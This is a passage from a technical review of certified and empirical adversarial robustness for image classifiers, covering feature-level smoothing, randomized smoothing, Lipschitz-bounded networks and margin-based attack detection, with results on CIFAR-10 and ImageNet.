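*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023; first presented at a workshop in 2021) combines feature noise with a vote. The network's first part, the encoder, computes a mean and a standard deviation for every feature of a picture. The program draws 100 random feature vectors from these distributions and passes each through a small final network. It returns the most common label, or rejects the picture if too few runs agree. The repeated runs add only about 2% to the computation because the encoder runs once.

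The method uses adversarial training, with penalties that keep the feature distributions close to a standard normal and the outputs consistent between draws of the noise. Another penalty compares the feature distributions of a picture and its attacked copy. When the two have the same standard deviations, this penalty equals half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. This is the right quantity to reduce, because feature noise only protects against shifts that are small compared with the noise. But the penalty applies only to attacks found in training, so it sets no limit on what other attacks can do.

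The method therefore certifies nothing about changes to the input. Addepalli and colleagues support it with attacks instead. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and counted a picture as robust only if it withstood all six attacks:

| | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight perturbation | 80.58% | 49.80% | 53.01% |
| Their network, noise off | 80.51% | 50.64% | |
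| Their network, noise on | 77.68% | 51.00% | 56.16% |

Turning on the noise raised robust accuracy by 0.36 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.83 points. On CIFAR-100, it did not raise robust accuracy at all and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than four points. Nearly all the robustness must therefore come from the training.

The last column counts only pictures that the network either always accepted and classified correctly, or accepted and misclassified under at least one attack. The network does better there than the comparison network because it accepted fewer errors, 33.69% of all test pictures compared with 39.05%. But it also always accepted and correctly classified slightly fewer pictures, 43.16% compared with 44.06%. Accepting fewer errors is useful if a rejection is harmless, but attacks could get up to 47.42% of the pictures rejected.

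Averaging gradients with EOT did not strengthen the attacks, and the Square attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. Popovic and colleagues showed for parametric noise injection that such checks are not proof. Here, though, the noise contributes so little that there is hardly any gain to question.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents certification methods for deep representations, so smoothing in feature space can be certified as well as tested empirically.

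### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a picture's label without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A change just short of the certified radius may leave the top two classes almost tied, so that the program usually declines to answer. The label of g hasn't changed, but the lack of an answer may still be a problem for a car. *Position* (2025) gives the general caution in its subtitle, "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

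The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower limit on the probability is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes therefore takes more noise, and more noise hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 28 in L2, over forty times the radius in the first example. The base classifier must learn to recognise such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy copies. The table gives their ImageNet results with the best σ for each radius:

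| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

### L-infinity budgets in high dimension

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, so the certificate of 0.64 does not cover it. The certificate does cover every L-infinity change up to 0.64/√3,072, or just under 3/255. For the certificate to reach 8/255 with the same σ, the correct class would have to win 99.975% of the votes.

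The defender could add more noise instead. If the correct class wins 99% of the votes, covering an L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the same change has an L2 length of 12.2 and requires a σ of 5.2. A certified L2 radius of 1.0 on such a picture doesn't cover a change of 1/255 to every value.

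Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another and averaging them removes some of the noise. Doubling the width and height allows σ to double, but also doubles the length of a change that moves every pixel by the L-infinity limit, so the number of pixels is not an obstacle by itself. Still, they used a σ of at most 1.0 in the ImageNet results above, a fifth of what a guarantee at 8/255 would need.

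Other kinds of noise have not solved the problem. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best L-infinity certificates from smoothing came from converting L2 certificates in this way. Blum and colleagues (2020) state in their title that random smoothing might be unable to certify L-infinity robustness for high-dimensional images.

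### Bounding the network itself

Smoothing gives a certificate because it limits how fast the vote can change with the input. A defender can also build that limit into the network, and then no noise is needed. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, here the fastest rate at which the vector of logits can change with the input in L2. If F_y is the highest logit, the label cannot change within an L2 radius of

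(F_y − max_{j≠y} F_j) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because a logit shift of a given length closes the gap most when it lowers the top logit and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. A shift of length 1 can move each by 0.71, closing the gap by 1.41. With L = 1, a logit margin of 0.6 thus certifies a radius of 0.42. For L-infinity changes, with L measured in the same norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

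Rescaling the logits does not affect this radius, because L changes by the same factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* also stresses that the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same nearby, even if that prediction is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that are both correctly classified and certified.

An upper limit on L is easy to compute by multiplying the layers' limits, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a limit of about a million. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to 1. A matrix meets this limit if its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices preserve every length, so they meet the limit without shrinking the signal. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

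A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't guarantee a useful radius, since the logit margins may still be tiny. The network is therefore trained to reach a logit margin of at least √2·ε, where ε is the radius to certify. This resembles the earlier margin losses, but here a larger logit margin moves the decision boundary farther from the input, because the network can't increase the margin by becoming steeper.

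### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters. Earlier methods usually converted free parameters into orthogonal matrices, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates orthogonal matrices directly and, in place of convolutions, shifts the picture's features to neighbouring positions. With synthetic training pictures, a 512-million-parameter version classified 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42).

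Adversarially trained networks have much higher measured accuracy, but no proof guarantees it. For example, ViT-L/2 reaches 86.06% at the larger L2 budget of 0.5.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks do at an L2 radius of 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025 paper) uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the diffusion model becomes part of f.

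| ImageNet, L2 radius | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | | 49% | 37% | |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Lipschitz-bounded network, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | | 22.4% | |

The best Lipschitz-bounded network classifies 57.0% of pictures correctly without any attack, and the diffusion-based classifier is certified on a larger share than that at a radius of 1.0. But a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network and is certain, while a smoothing certificate takes many runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

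DiffPure works in a similar way, so a majority vote over its runs could have a certificate too, but the ten votes in the tests described earlier are far too few for a useful one. Even if all ten agree, the lower limit on the probability of the winning class is 0.501 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of about 0.003σ.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports still higher figures for L1 changes, which are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all values. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method. The new method also certifies pictures nearly ten times as fast, by calculating the effect of the noise on a locally linearised copy of the network. A certificate for that copy covers the real network only if the approximation error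 has a proven limit. A linear estimate of the distance to the boundary can be many times too large, as with the large-margin loss, so it would be premature to rank these figures with the others.

L2 certificates also guarantee little against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a Lipschitz-bounded network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. Under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. Networks trained for L-infinity certification reach 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255, but classify only about half of unaltered images correctly.

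### Detecting attacks by their small margin

Zhang and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to detect adversarial examples instead of resisting them. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε has to spend part of it reaching the boundary and has only the rest to go beyond it. The logit margin in favour of the wrong class can therefore be at most

√2 · L · ε − (logit margin of the original picture).

The detector has no access to the original picture, but that picture's margin can't be negative if the network classified it correctly. Flagging every input with a margin below √2·L·ε therefore catches all successful attacks within the budget ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.14.

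They tested this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose Lipschitz constant is known to be 1. The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 10.5% of unaltered pictures at a budget of 0.1 and 95% at 1.0. Flagging pictures whose certified radius is smaller than the budget gave more false alarms, 22.0% at 0.1. By the formulas above, the two rules should flag the same pictures, so the detector's lower rate must come from some other difference between the calculations, such as the constant, rather than from detection itself.

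For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. The estimate comes from how much the logit margin changes between the input and a copy that the detector has itself attacked. On a standard VGG-16, the simpler of their two detectors caught every attack in the main CIFAR-10 tests:

| L2 budget | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures flagged | 15.3% | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% |
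| Attacks flagged with a certificate | 63.2% | 76.4% | 83.4% | 82.6% |

The second row is weaker than a normal certificate. The proof applies to an attacked picture only if the estimate of L reaches a threshold that depends on the original picture. Researchers can check this in an experiment, where they have both pictures, but a detector in use cannot. The percentages also describe only the attacks the researchers tried, so they don't guarantee that the detector would catch a similar share of new ones.

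Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that looked for the change that gave the wrong class the largest margin. At most 2.8% of these attacks on ImageNet fooled the network and escaped detection. But the cut-off rises and falls with the estimate of L, and the attack did not try to lower that estimate. An attacker who found an input where the estimate is low might escape detection with a smaller margin.
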